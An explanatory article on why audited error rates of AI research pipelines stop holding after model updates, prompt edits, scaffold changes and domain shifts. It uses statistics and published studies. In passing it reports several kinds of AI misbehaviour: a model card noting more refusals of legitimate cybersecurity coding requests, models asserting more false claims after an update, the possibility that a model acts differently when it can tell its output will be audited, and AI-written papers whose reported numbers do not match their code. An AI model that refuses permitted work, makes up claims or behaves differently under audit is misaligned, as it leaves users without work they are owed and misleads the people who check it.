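# Why error rates measured on AI-generated research stop holding after model updates, prompt changes and shifts of domain

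## What a spot-check error rate measures and what it assumes

AI research systems answer a question with a report containing numbers, citations and conclusions. Checking a whole report can take days, so people who rely on these systems usually check part of it and use the result to decide how far to trust the rest. They check individual claims, where a claim is one checkable statement, such as a number, a citation or a step in a proof. The audited error rate is the share of claims in a random sample that turn out to be wrong.

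People tend to assume that a spot-check error rate also applies to the unchecked claims in the same reports and to reports the system has yet to write. The second assumption is much less safe, because the company behind the system may replace the model, an engineer may rewrite the prompts, or users may ask about another field.

### From a question to a set of claims

A pipeline is the whole system that produces the research: a language model, its prompts, its tools and data sources, and the scaffold, which is the software around the model that plans steps, calls tools, manages memory and assembles the output. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, the system runs up to ten tasks, which are data analyses in code or literature searches. It saves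 summaries of the results in a shared store, which it queries to decide what to do next. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a publication or a code notebook.

Errors can enter at any of these stages, including the last one, where the system turns files into prose. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 AI-written papers. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

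A spot check takes some claims from finished reports and gives them to a checker, the person, model or procedure that judges whether each claim is right. To check Kosmos, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to reproduce each one or find support for it in the literature, without showing them the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

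### Six wrong in 300

Suppose a laboratory uses a pipeline like this for a few months, draws 300 claims at random from the reports, and finds 6 of them wrong. It reports an error rate of 2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

The interval accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled. Another 300 claims from the same reports might have included 3 wrong ones, or 10, so the interval gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced 6. At a true rate of 0.7%, a sample of 300 would contain 6 or more errors only about one time in forty, and at 4.3% it would contain 6 or fewer about as rarely. The interval is called "exact" because its limits come directly from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of independent yes-or-no outcomes with a constant probability. The usual normal approximation gives 0.4% to 3.6% here, which is too low at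 both ends. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) cites work showing that such approximations can be inaccurate on datasets of up to 100 items. This sample is larger, but when the error rate is low, the number of errors matters more than the number of claims, and the laboratory has only six errors.

The interval accounts only for the chance involved in choosing which claims to check. If the laboratory had checked 3,000 claims and found 60 wrong, the interval would have narrowed to about 1.5% to 2.6%. But the larger sample would not correct for a checker who misses half the errors, or show whether the rate would hold for a new model next month.

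In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) distinguished enumerative studies, which count what is in an existing set of things, from analytic studies, which guide action on the process that will make the next ones. Assaying a shipload of ore to settle its price is enumerative, while comparing two varieties of wheat for future planting is analytic. Deming told them apart by imagining a 100% sample. Assaying all the ore would settle the price, within the limits of the assay, but measuring every plant in last year's field would still leave next year's harvest uncertain. Similarly, if the laboratory checked every claim its pipeline has ever made, it would eliminate sampling error but still have no statistical guarantee about tomorrow's report.

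Old figures can still be useful for prediction. Deming described a railway that hauled iron ore, where two years of tests had found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore per car. The engineers and accountants used the result for later years because they knew the railway well enough to be confident that it would hold. Statistical theory could not have given them that confidence. A laboratory that applies its 2% error rate to later work needs somebody who knows the pipeline equally well and can explain why nothing relevant has changed.

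### What the sample takes for granted

The first assumption is random sampling, which means every claim had a known chance of selection. Without it, the interval has no meaning. Mitchener and colleagues used their judgement to choose three Kosmos reports as "representative". Deming held that judgement samples in enumerative work are worth no more than the reputation of whoever signs the report. The 79.4% figure may well be close to the true value for Kosmos reports of that period, but nobody can calculate how close.

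Claims do not need equal chances of being selected for a spot-check, as long as the auditor knows those chances and weights the result. The system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) answers questions from European heart-disease guidelines, and its automatic verifier had accepted 14,274 claims. Experts reviewed 100 of them blind, 89 chosen at random and 11 that a judge within the system had disputed. They found errors in 2.2% of the random claims and 27.3% of the disputed ones. Pooling the two groups gives an error rate of 5%. But disputed claims made up only about 4% of the accepted pool, by calculation from the published figures, and weighting each group by its real share gives an estimate of 3.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Checking suspicious claims is a good way to find more errors per hour, but the auditor has to apply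 this weighting before quoting a rate.

The binomial calculation also assumes that the claims are independent, which is rarely true in a research report. A typical Kosmos narrative contains 25 claims that rest on eight or nine agent runs, so one faulty analysis can make several claims wrong. In the cardiology review, two of the five errors were the same wrong heart-rate threshold in two different answers.

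Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of sampled claims per group and ρ measures how alike the claims in a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent claims that would carry the same information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through an example with groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, where the design effect is 3.4. If the laboratory's 300 claims had come from 12 complete narratives of 25 claims each, with the same ρ, they would carry about as much information as 88 independent claims, and the correct interval would be roughly twice as wide as the one the laboratory reported. The 0.1 is illustrative and was not measured on any research pipeline. Sampling one or two claims from each of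 many reports avoids most of this problem, but a wrong value in a shared database can still cause errors across reports.

The calculation also assumes that the checker's verdicts are correct, so the error rate depends on what the checker counts as wrong. In the data of Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a procedure that only checks whether a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers, and an auditor using it would report a low error rate in good faith.

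A spot-check error rate assumes that outputs do not depend on whether anyone will audit them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that many published AI-generated papers have had some manual editing, and that few studies have examined raw output. For that reason, it checks its own system's unedited papers against the code and experimental results. If a laboratory's staff tidy up the reports that will be audited, or run those jobs with a larger computing budget, the measured error rate applies only to reports produced that way. A model might also work differently if it could tell from its prompt that its output would be checked. Drawing the sample from finished reports that people have already used removes most opportunities for such differences.

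### Drawn from the same process

A measured error rate can predict future errors only if the last assumption holds, that future claims come from the same process as the sampled ones. *Underlying Assumptions*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a well-behaved measurement process as one whose data behave like random drawings from a fixed distribution, with a fixed location (its centre) and a fixed variation. When each claim is either right or wrong, the centre is the error rate, which also determines the variation. The requirement is therefore that claims behave like random drawings with a constant error rate.

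Statisticians call a process stationary when its statistical properties do not change with time. Imperial College London's *Time Series* gives the example of a heart rate, which fluctuates slightly at rest while its average and spread stay constant. When the person starts running, the average changes. A research pipeline can also vary between runs and still be stationary. Kosmos may make different discoveries from the same starting point, but this alone does not invalidate an error rate, provided the probability of a wrong claim stays the same from run to run. If that probability changes, the process is nonstationary.

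Exchangeability is a related but stricter condition. Claims are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change the probability of any particular pattern of right and wrong claims. A forecast requires the sampled claims and the future ones to be exchangeable with each other, so a claim's date should give no information about its chance of being wrong. When errors cluster, with several in one bad report, individual claims are not exchangeable even if the long-run error rate is steady. The usual remedy is to shuffle whole reports instead of individual claims.

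An average cannot reveal a failure of this kind because, as Deming observed, means and standard errors are the same whatever order the observations arrived in. Suppose the laboratory sorts its 300 claims by date and finds all 6 errors among the last 60. The overall error rate is still 2%, but it is 0% for the first 240 claims and 10% for the rest. If the claims were exchangeable, the chance of all 6 errors falling in the last 60 would be about 1 in 19,000. Something probably changed around claim 240, so 2% is a poor estimate of the chance that claim 301 is wrong.

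In AI pipelines, it is often easy to identify what has changed. A configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompts, scaffold, tools and settings in use, and developers change it often. Mitchener and colleagues published their 79.4% accuracy figure for Kosmos in November 2025. By May 2026, White, Skarlinski and colleagues were calling that system "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos*. The legacy system passed each task to a specialised agent with hand-made tools. The developers had since moved its world model, the shared store of findings, into a persistent agent that writes its own code. The 79.4% describes three reports from the legacy system, and the current product's accuracy may be higher or lower.

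Human research has no fixed error rate either. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5 checker over 2,500 published papers on AI and found an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. These figures are mistakes per paper, not the share of claims that were wrong. Of the mistakes the checker flagged, 83.2% were real, and it caught 60% of the mistakes planted to test it.

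### Shares and rates

A single percentage hides the fact that some kinds of claim go wrong far more often than others. Written out, the overall rate R is a sum over kinds of claim:

R = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here w is the share of all claims that belong to a given kind, and e is the error rate for that kind under the current configuration. The shares add up to 1 and together make up the claim mix.

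Kosmos illustrates the formula because the experts' results are broken down by type of statement. The published percentages are consistent with 55 data analysis statements, 28 literature statements and 19 synthesis statements, in which Kosmos interprets its findings.

| Kind of statement | Share (w) | Error rate (e) | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 53.9% | 14.5% | 7.8 points |
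| Literature | 27.5% | 17.9% | 4.9 points |
| Synthesis | 18.6% | 42.1% | 7.8 points |
| All | 100% | 20.6% | 20.6 points |

Synthesis makes up less than a fifth of the statements but contributes as many errors as data analysis, which makes up more than half. If a user asks for more interpretation and the mix becomes 30% data analysis, 20% literature and 50% synthesis, the overall error rate rises to 29%, even though the error rate for each type of statement stays the same. If the mix stays the same but a better model halves the error rate on synthesis, the overall rate falls to about 16.7%.

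In general, with primes for the values after a change, the movement splits exactly into two parts:

R′ − R = Σ (w′ − w)e + Σ w′(e′ − e)

The left-hand sum is the effect of the mix, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the error rates. They can have opposite signs, so an overall rate that stays at 2% doesn't prove that the mix and the error rates stayed the same. Each e can also stay the same while the results on individual tasks change, because a model update usually corrects some old errors and introduces negative flips, which are tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If users bring a kind of claim that the audit never sampled, the sum gains a term for which the laboratory has no estimate.

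A separate error rate for each kind is hard to estimate from samples this small. The 42.1% for synthesis comes from 8 errors in 19 statements. Even if those statements were independent random draws, which is a generous assumption, the exact confidence interval runs from about 20% to 67%. Dividing the laboratory's 6 errors among four or five kinds would leave some kinds with one error or none.

The formula also describes the true rate, but the laboratory records only what its checker reports, and that can change even when w and e do not. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI products that write up medical consultations, the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, with a different model and surrounding software, regrade 30 of the agents' submissions, and it passed twice as many as the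 official judge.

Telling these causes apart afterwards requires more information than the percentage. AutoPaper, the drafting system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), keeps an audit record of each sentence's source, verdict and validator version, and logs which model it used in each run. The laboratory that found 6 errors in 300 claims would need about as much information: the kind and date of each sampled claim, the configuration that produced it, who or what judged it, and the rules used to judge it.

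## How a model update changes the error rate

Suppose the laboratory that found 6 errors in 300 claims switches its pipeline to a newer version of the same language model. The prompts, tools, research questions and checker stay the same, and the new version scores higher on the usual benchmarks. The error rate could still rise above the old 2%, because an update usually makes some correct answers wrong. When nearly all the answers were correct before the update, these new errors can outnumber the ones it fixes.

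### Repairs and breakages

A negative flip is a right answer that becomes wrong after an update, and a positive flip is the reverse. The computer vision paper *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all the questions in the test. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the questions the old version answered correctly, so their rate is the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong. In one of their comparisons, 365 answers out of 3,000 went from right to wrong, which is 12.2% of all the answers but 29.3% of the 1,245 that the old model had right. The rest of this section uses Sheng and Lu's definition.

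Write e for the old error rate, f for the share of old errors that the update fixes, and n for the negative flip rate. The new version inherits the errors it did not fix, which make up e(1 − f) of all answers. It also breaks a share n of the answers that used to be right, and those made up 1 − e of the total. The new error rate is therefore

e′ = e(1 − f) + (1 − e)n

A hypothetical update fixes half the old errors and breaks 1.5% of the correct answers among 10,000 answers from each of two pipelines.

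| | Old error rate of 20% | Old error rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the update | 2,000 | 200 |
| Old errors that remain | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct answers that break | 120 | 147 |
| Errors after the update | 1,120 | 247 |
| New error rate | 11.2% | 2.47% |
| Share of errors that are new | 11% | 60% |

The same update nearly halves the bad pipeline's error rate but raises the good one's by almost a quarter, because the good pipeline had only 200 errors to fix and 9,800 correct answers to break. Setting e′ equal to e gives the break-even error rate, n/(f + n), which is about 2.9% here. The update raises the error rate of a pipeline that started below that level.

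The example assumes that n is the same for both pipelines, which may not be true. An update might break a smaller share of the correct answers in a pipeline that is right 98% of the time than in one that is right 80% of the time. But if the old error rate is 2% and the update fixes half the errors, it lowers the error rate only if it breaks fewer than 1 in 98 correct answers.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls the 60% in the last row the negative flip impact, the proportion of the new version's errors that users would have avoided by not updating. For people who check research, this figure may matter more than the small rise in the overall rate. Staff who have read a pipeline's reports for months learn where it goes wrong, perhaps in unit conversions or in one awkward database, and they look there first. After this update, 147 of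 the 247 errors are in places where the old version was right.

Rechecking the known mistakes would mislead the laboratory. It would find that half of them had gone and would probably conclude that the pipeline had become twice as reliable. A list of past errors can be used to estimate f but not n, because it contains no correct answers. A fresh random sample would reflect both, but 300 new claims would contain about 7 errors on average instead of 6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

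### How often correct answers break

Sheng and Lu provide the kind of data the equation requires. They compared old and new versions of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, released between July 2023 and April 2025. Five of the six updates replace a model with its ordinary successor in the same family. Sheng and Lu treat the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger.

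Both versions in each pair answered the same questions from six benchmarks: two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), and two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP), which the researchers graded by running the code against unit tests. The models always output the most probable next token, so random variation between runs could not cause a flip.

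The table gives the negative flip rate for the five ordinary updates, with the counts for the two programming benchmarks.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% (15 of 125) | 13.5% (40 of 296) |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% (17 of 86) | 10.1% (26 of 257) |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% (10 of 43) | 14.0% (17 of 121) |
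| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% (12 of 115) | 11.7% (29 of 248) |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% (17 of 67) | 12.9% (24 of 186) |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 combinations. The exception was Llama on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 0.6 points. In that case, 277 correct answers became wrong and about 259 wrong answers became correct (the second figure is calculated from the published ones), so average accuracy barely changed even though hundreds of individual results did.

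Some of the answers that became wrong after the update look plausible. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 gave the benchmark's answer, the blue whale, but Qwen 3 gave the howler monkey. In a word problem about a teacher who takes five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, Qwen 3 gave $2,925 for the week instead of $7,425. Its figure is the total for Saturday and a single weekday. A reader who had come to trust the pipeline's arithmetic could easily miss the error.

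The highest rates in the table probably overstate the problem for a good research pipeline. Accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so many of the "correct" answers must have been lucky guesses, which are unlikely to stay correct when the model changes. The closest match to a reliable pipeline is Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, where the old model solved more than 90% of the problems and the update broke 31 of its 1,196 correct answers. That rate, 2.6%, is still higher than the 1.5% in the worked example. If the update also fixed half the old errors, the break-even point would be about 4.9%.

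The size of the improvement a vendor announces is a poor guide to n. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that model updates with smaller performance gains had more negative flips. This is partly arithmetic, since the gain is repairs minus breakages. But only some of Sheng and Lu's results fit the pattern. Mistral's update fits, since it raised the MATH score by 1.8 points but broke more than half of the model's correct answers. The update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 doesn't, because it gained only 3.1 points on GSM8K and had the lowest flip rate of all. On GPQA, the largest gain came with the highest flip rate.

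*MUSCLE* also trained an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, that reduced negative flips while keeping most of the gain. The technique is useful to whoever trains the model, but customers of a closed service cannot apply it themselves.

### Looking for the broken answers

Sheng and Lu mainly asked whether a laboratory could predict which answers an update had broken, so that its checkers could go straight to them. They tested two kinds of signal. Some use one model alone, such as its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, such as likelihood drift, which measures the difference between the probabilities they assign to the same text.

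Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen broken answer above a randomly chosen surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and on the simpler mathematics too it was usually enough without comparing the two versions. On MATH and the programming tasks, the comparison added information more often, but not reliably. For HumanEval, likelihood drift improved the prediction by about 0.2 for the Gemma update and worsened it by about 0.1 for the Mistral one. No signal was best on every task or for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

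Those scores also assume that someone already knows which old answers were right, which is seldom true in practice. Without that assumption, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong.

Sheng and Lu also tested whether the answers that broke after the update were the ones the old model had been unsure about. If so, experience with the old model would still be useful. On MMLU-Pro they often were, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval the scores ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so for code, the old model's uncertainty was little better than guessing at predicting which answers would break.

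They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model for three combinations of update and task, choosing the signals after seeing the results. In the best of the three, this corrected 29.4% of the broken answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, accuracy stayed level or fell by 0.3 points, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly.

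The models in the study are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none used a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. (Qwen 3 has one, but the researchers switched it off.) The programming counts are also small, so Mistral's 10 flips in 43 have a wide exact 95% interval, about 12% to 39%. And a benchmark question is much simpler than a claim in a research report, which may depend on a dozen earlier steps. The table's values of n are therefore not reliable estimates for a current research pipeline. The equation, which holds for a model of any size, does carry over, and so does the finding that n can be large while average accuracy goes up.

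### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought wide public attention to the worry that an update might make a model worse. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. In identifying prime numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 wrote out its steps in March, averaging 638 characters per answer, but in June it mostly just answered yes or no.

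*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, objected that this was not evidence of lost ability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which the developer does not repeat. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheaper and happens regularly, so a model can start to respond differently without losing any ability.

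The newsletter's writers also found that the test was flawed because the first version of the study used only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite, so the apparent decline was largely a switch from one guess to the other.

The 84.0% and 51.1% above come from the revised study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, probably because the two groups chose different composites. The newsletter had removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random and so included many even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version could recognise as composite. The apparent size of the decline depends on the mix of questions, just as an overall error rate depends on the mix of claims.

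The code results best support the newsletter's distinction. Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and when the researchers removed them, 70% of its programs passed. GPT-4 had become better at programming, although its output worked less often in software that expected only code.

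The distinction between a change in behaviour and a loss of ability is little comfort to somebody with an audited error rate, though, because an audit measures what a pipeline delivers with its existing prompts and software. AI as Normal Technology itself pointed out that either can break a working application. A change in behaviour can also fix a broken one. Chen and colleagues tested a ready-made agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. With GPT-4, its rate of exact answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% between versions. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but put it in a format that the agent's software could not read. With GPT-3.5, the same agent's rate fell by almost 9 percentage points. Zou told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say, in general, whether either model was getting better or worse.

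A less dramatic result in the study is closer to what happens in a reliable pipeline. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong. As a share of the answers that were originally right, that is a negative flip rate of roughly 5% to 9%.

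Some of the answers that change after an update would have changed without it. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions, but two runs of the March version also differed from each other in 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version in 7.0%. Most research pipelines also vary from run to run, so a laboratory that compares versions should run the old one twice to measure how much its output changes without an update.

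### When the new version answers more

The update equation assumes that both versions answer the same questions, but a newer model may also attempt questions that the old one would have left unanswered. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the developer's report on its tests of those models, describes a case of this. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 was more accurate than its predecessor o1 (0.59 against 0.47), but it also had a higher hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up (0.33 against 0.16).

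OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but that more research was needed to understand the cause. Neither figure is exactly defined, and Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI did not seem to have published any further details of the test. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. On that reading, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1, and the share of answers that were wrong would have risen from about 25% for o1 to 36% for o3.

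This is progress if models are ranked by the number of questions they get right, but a researcher who relies on whatever the model asserts would find about twice as many false statements. Since o1 had often made no claim, many of the new errors may not be negative flips, where a right answer becomes a wrong one. The output of a research pipeline can change even more, because a new model can write a longer report with different claims. To measure flips, a laboratory therefore needs to run both versions on a reference set, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The extra claims in a new report have no old result to compare with, so measuring their error rate requires a fresh sample.

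### What later models show

Newer models make fewer factual errors on most published measures. OpenAI's error rate rose with o3 but fell with GPT-5. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports incorrect claims at 4.5% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 12.7% for o3. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement in hallucination over Sonnet 4.6, but also some setbacks, including more refusals of legitimate requests in coding tests related to cybersecurity.

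OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is much less likely to repeat errors that users had reported. The test uses conversations that users had flagged because an earlier model got something wrong, so it is a good test of fixed errors (f) but a weak one of new errors (n). It would catch a new error in one of those conversations, but it leaves out conversations in which the earlier models made no mistake.

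Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmarks, tested the same two models on difficult factual questions, including ones the old model had right. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, and accuracy rose by 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These rates look alarming because the company divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, so a model that never declines to answer scores 100% even if it makes only one mistake (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Together with the gain in accuracy, the lower rate means that wrong answers as a share of all questions fell by at least 44%. The old model was often wrong on these questions, so the update equation would lead us to expect a large improvement like this one.

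Among models with low error rates, the record is less consistent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 used a grading model with web access to check answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, and found GPT-5.2 "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. The news site AIgazine gives the card's figures as 1.1% of claims wrong for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. If these figures are right, the error rate rose with one update and fell with the next. Even if GPT-5.1 had fixed half of GPT-5's errors, getting just under 1% of the previously correct claims wrong would have produced the rise.

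These numbers are second-hand and have no error margins, and an AI did the grading, so the rise may not be real. Error rates can only be compared safely within a single test, so these figures also can't be compared with those in OpenAI's earlier chart, which puts GPT-5 at 4.5% rather than 1.1%.

### Why not keep the old version

One way to keep an old error rate valid is to keep using the model it was measured on. A laboratory can do this with an open-weight model for as long as it has the hardware, but the vendor of a closed model decides how long it stays available. AI as Normal Technology reported that in 2023 OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months and required developers to move on regularly. The o3 system card, from April 2025, now carries a notice on OpenAI's site that the system is no longer in production. Staying on one version also does not guarantee that the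 service stays the same, since vendors sometimes make changes they do not announce.

Replacements also arrive quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reported that GPT-5.2 came four weeks after GPT-5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and by 22 September had added two more GPT-6 models to its system card. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that from February 2024 to June 2026 a model held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

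A laboratory doesn't have to switch models when a better one comes out, and one with a 2% error rate has more reason than most not to. But a laboratory that always switched to the leading model, and took three months to collect the 300 claims for its audit, would typically change models once or twice before the audit was finished. Its 2% would then be an average over two or three models, and it would still be using only the last one.

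A laboratory that has to switch to a new model version can at least run both versions on its reference set while both are available, to estimate f and n on the same questions. After the vendor withdraws the old version, the laboratory can compare the new one only with the old answers it saved.

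## How prompts, scaffolds and serving change the rate under the same model name

A laboratory's error rate can change even when the model version stays the same, because the model is only one part of the configuration. The laboratory's engineers rewrite prompts and scaffolds, and search indexes add new documents. The provider also changes default settings and the software that runs the model, sometimes without telling anyone.

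### Prompts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probability of each possible next token from all the text before it. Any change to the prompt can therefore alter the output, even a change unrelated to the facts in question.

Early studies found very large effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied only formatting details, such as separators and spacing, in prompts with worked examples, and the accuracy of one Llama 2 model moved by up to 76 percentage points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023). Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many tests compared the probabilities of fixed answer options or accepted only one exact wording, so they marked correct answers wrong when a model phrased them differently. When a second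 language model judged the meaning of each answer instead, the results varied much less between prompts.

An audit in which people read claims for their meaning should avoid most of the scoring problem. But a pipeline often contains software that, like a strict scorer, requires the previous step's output in an exact format. This is why GPT-4's formatting marks caused trouble in 2023.

Prompt wording can also make the work itself worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an April 2026 change to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. To make the agent less wordy, engineers added a line to its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained, the engineers removed lines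 from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the engineers withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

A 3% drop is small on a benchmark where a model fails a third of the tasks, but losing 3 percentage points of accuracy would raise a research pipeline's error rate from 2% to 5%. Anthropic released the new prompt line on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user comparing that week's work with the previous week's would probably have blamed the new model for any effect of the prompt.

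### What the scaffold lets the model remember

The clearest measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games that a model has to work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found two causes of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score in the official scaffold, usually called a harness in such tests. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

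OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later ran a similar comparison. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for one model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

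| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at max and 45 at high. The effect of effort also depends on the harness, since scores vary by 45 points between effort levels on the Standard harness but by only about 3 on the other. Testing the effort setting on one harness would therefore show almost nothing about its effect on the other, so a laboratory that changes two layers cannot find the combined effect by measuring each change separately and adding the results.

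ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the model's efficiency with that of human players, so a score of 62.7% does not imply a 37.3% error rate. Writing a research report is also a different task from playing a game. But the trouble arose because later steps depend on what the system worked out earlier, and that is also true of a long research run.

People easily mistake a harness effect for a difference between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many outlets had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

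The same kind of memory loss can occur by accident in a released product. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn too, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. In a research pipeline, a bug like this would concentrate errors in paused runs, and an audit of uninterrupted runs would miss them.

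### Why FabScore cannot rank scaffolds

A scaffold also affects what a system does when it cannot carry out the experiment it planned. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked 144 AI-written papers against their accompanying code. Their procedure, FabScore, uses a coding agent to extract every numerical result and figure label as a separate claim. The agent reads the paper and code for contradictions, and runs the code if reading is not enough to check the claim.

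Each claim receives one of six verdicts. "Verified" means that the evidence supports the claim. "Data fabrication" means that the code uses different input data from what the paper describes, "experiment fabrication" means that it follows a different procedure, and "result fabrication" means that it produces a different number from the one reported. The other two verdicts cover claims that the agent could not check, because there was no relevant code or not enough evidence. The fabrication verdicts include ordinary programming bugs, so they do not imply intent.

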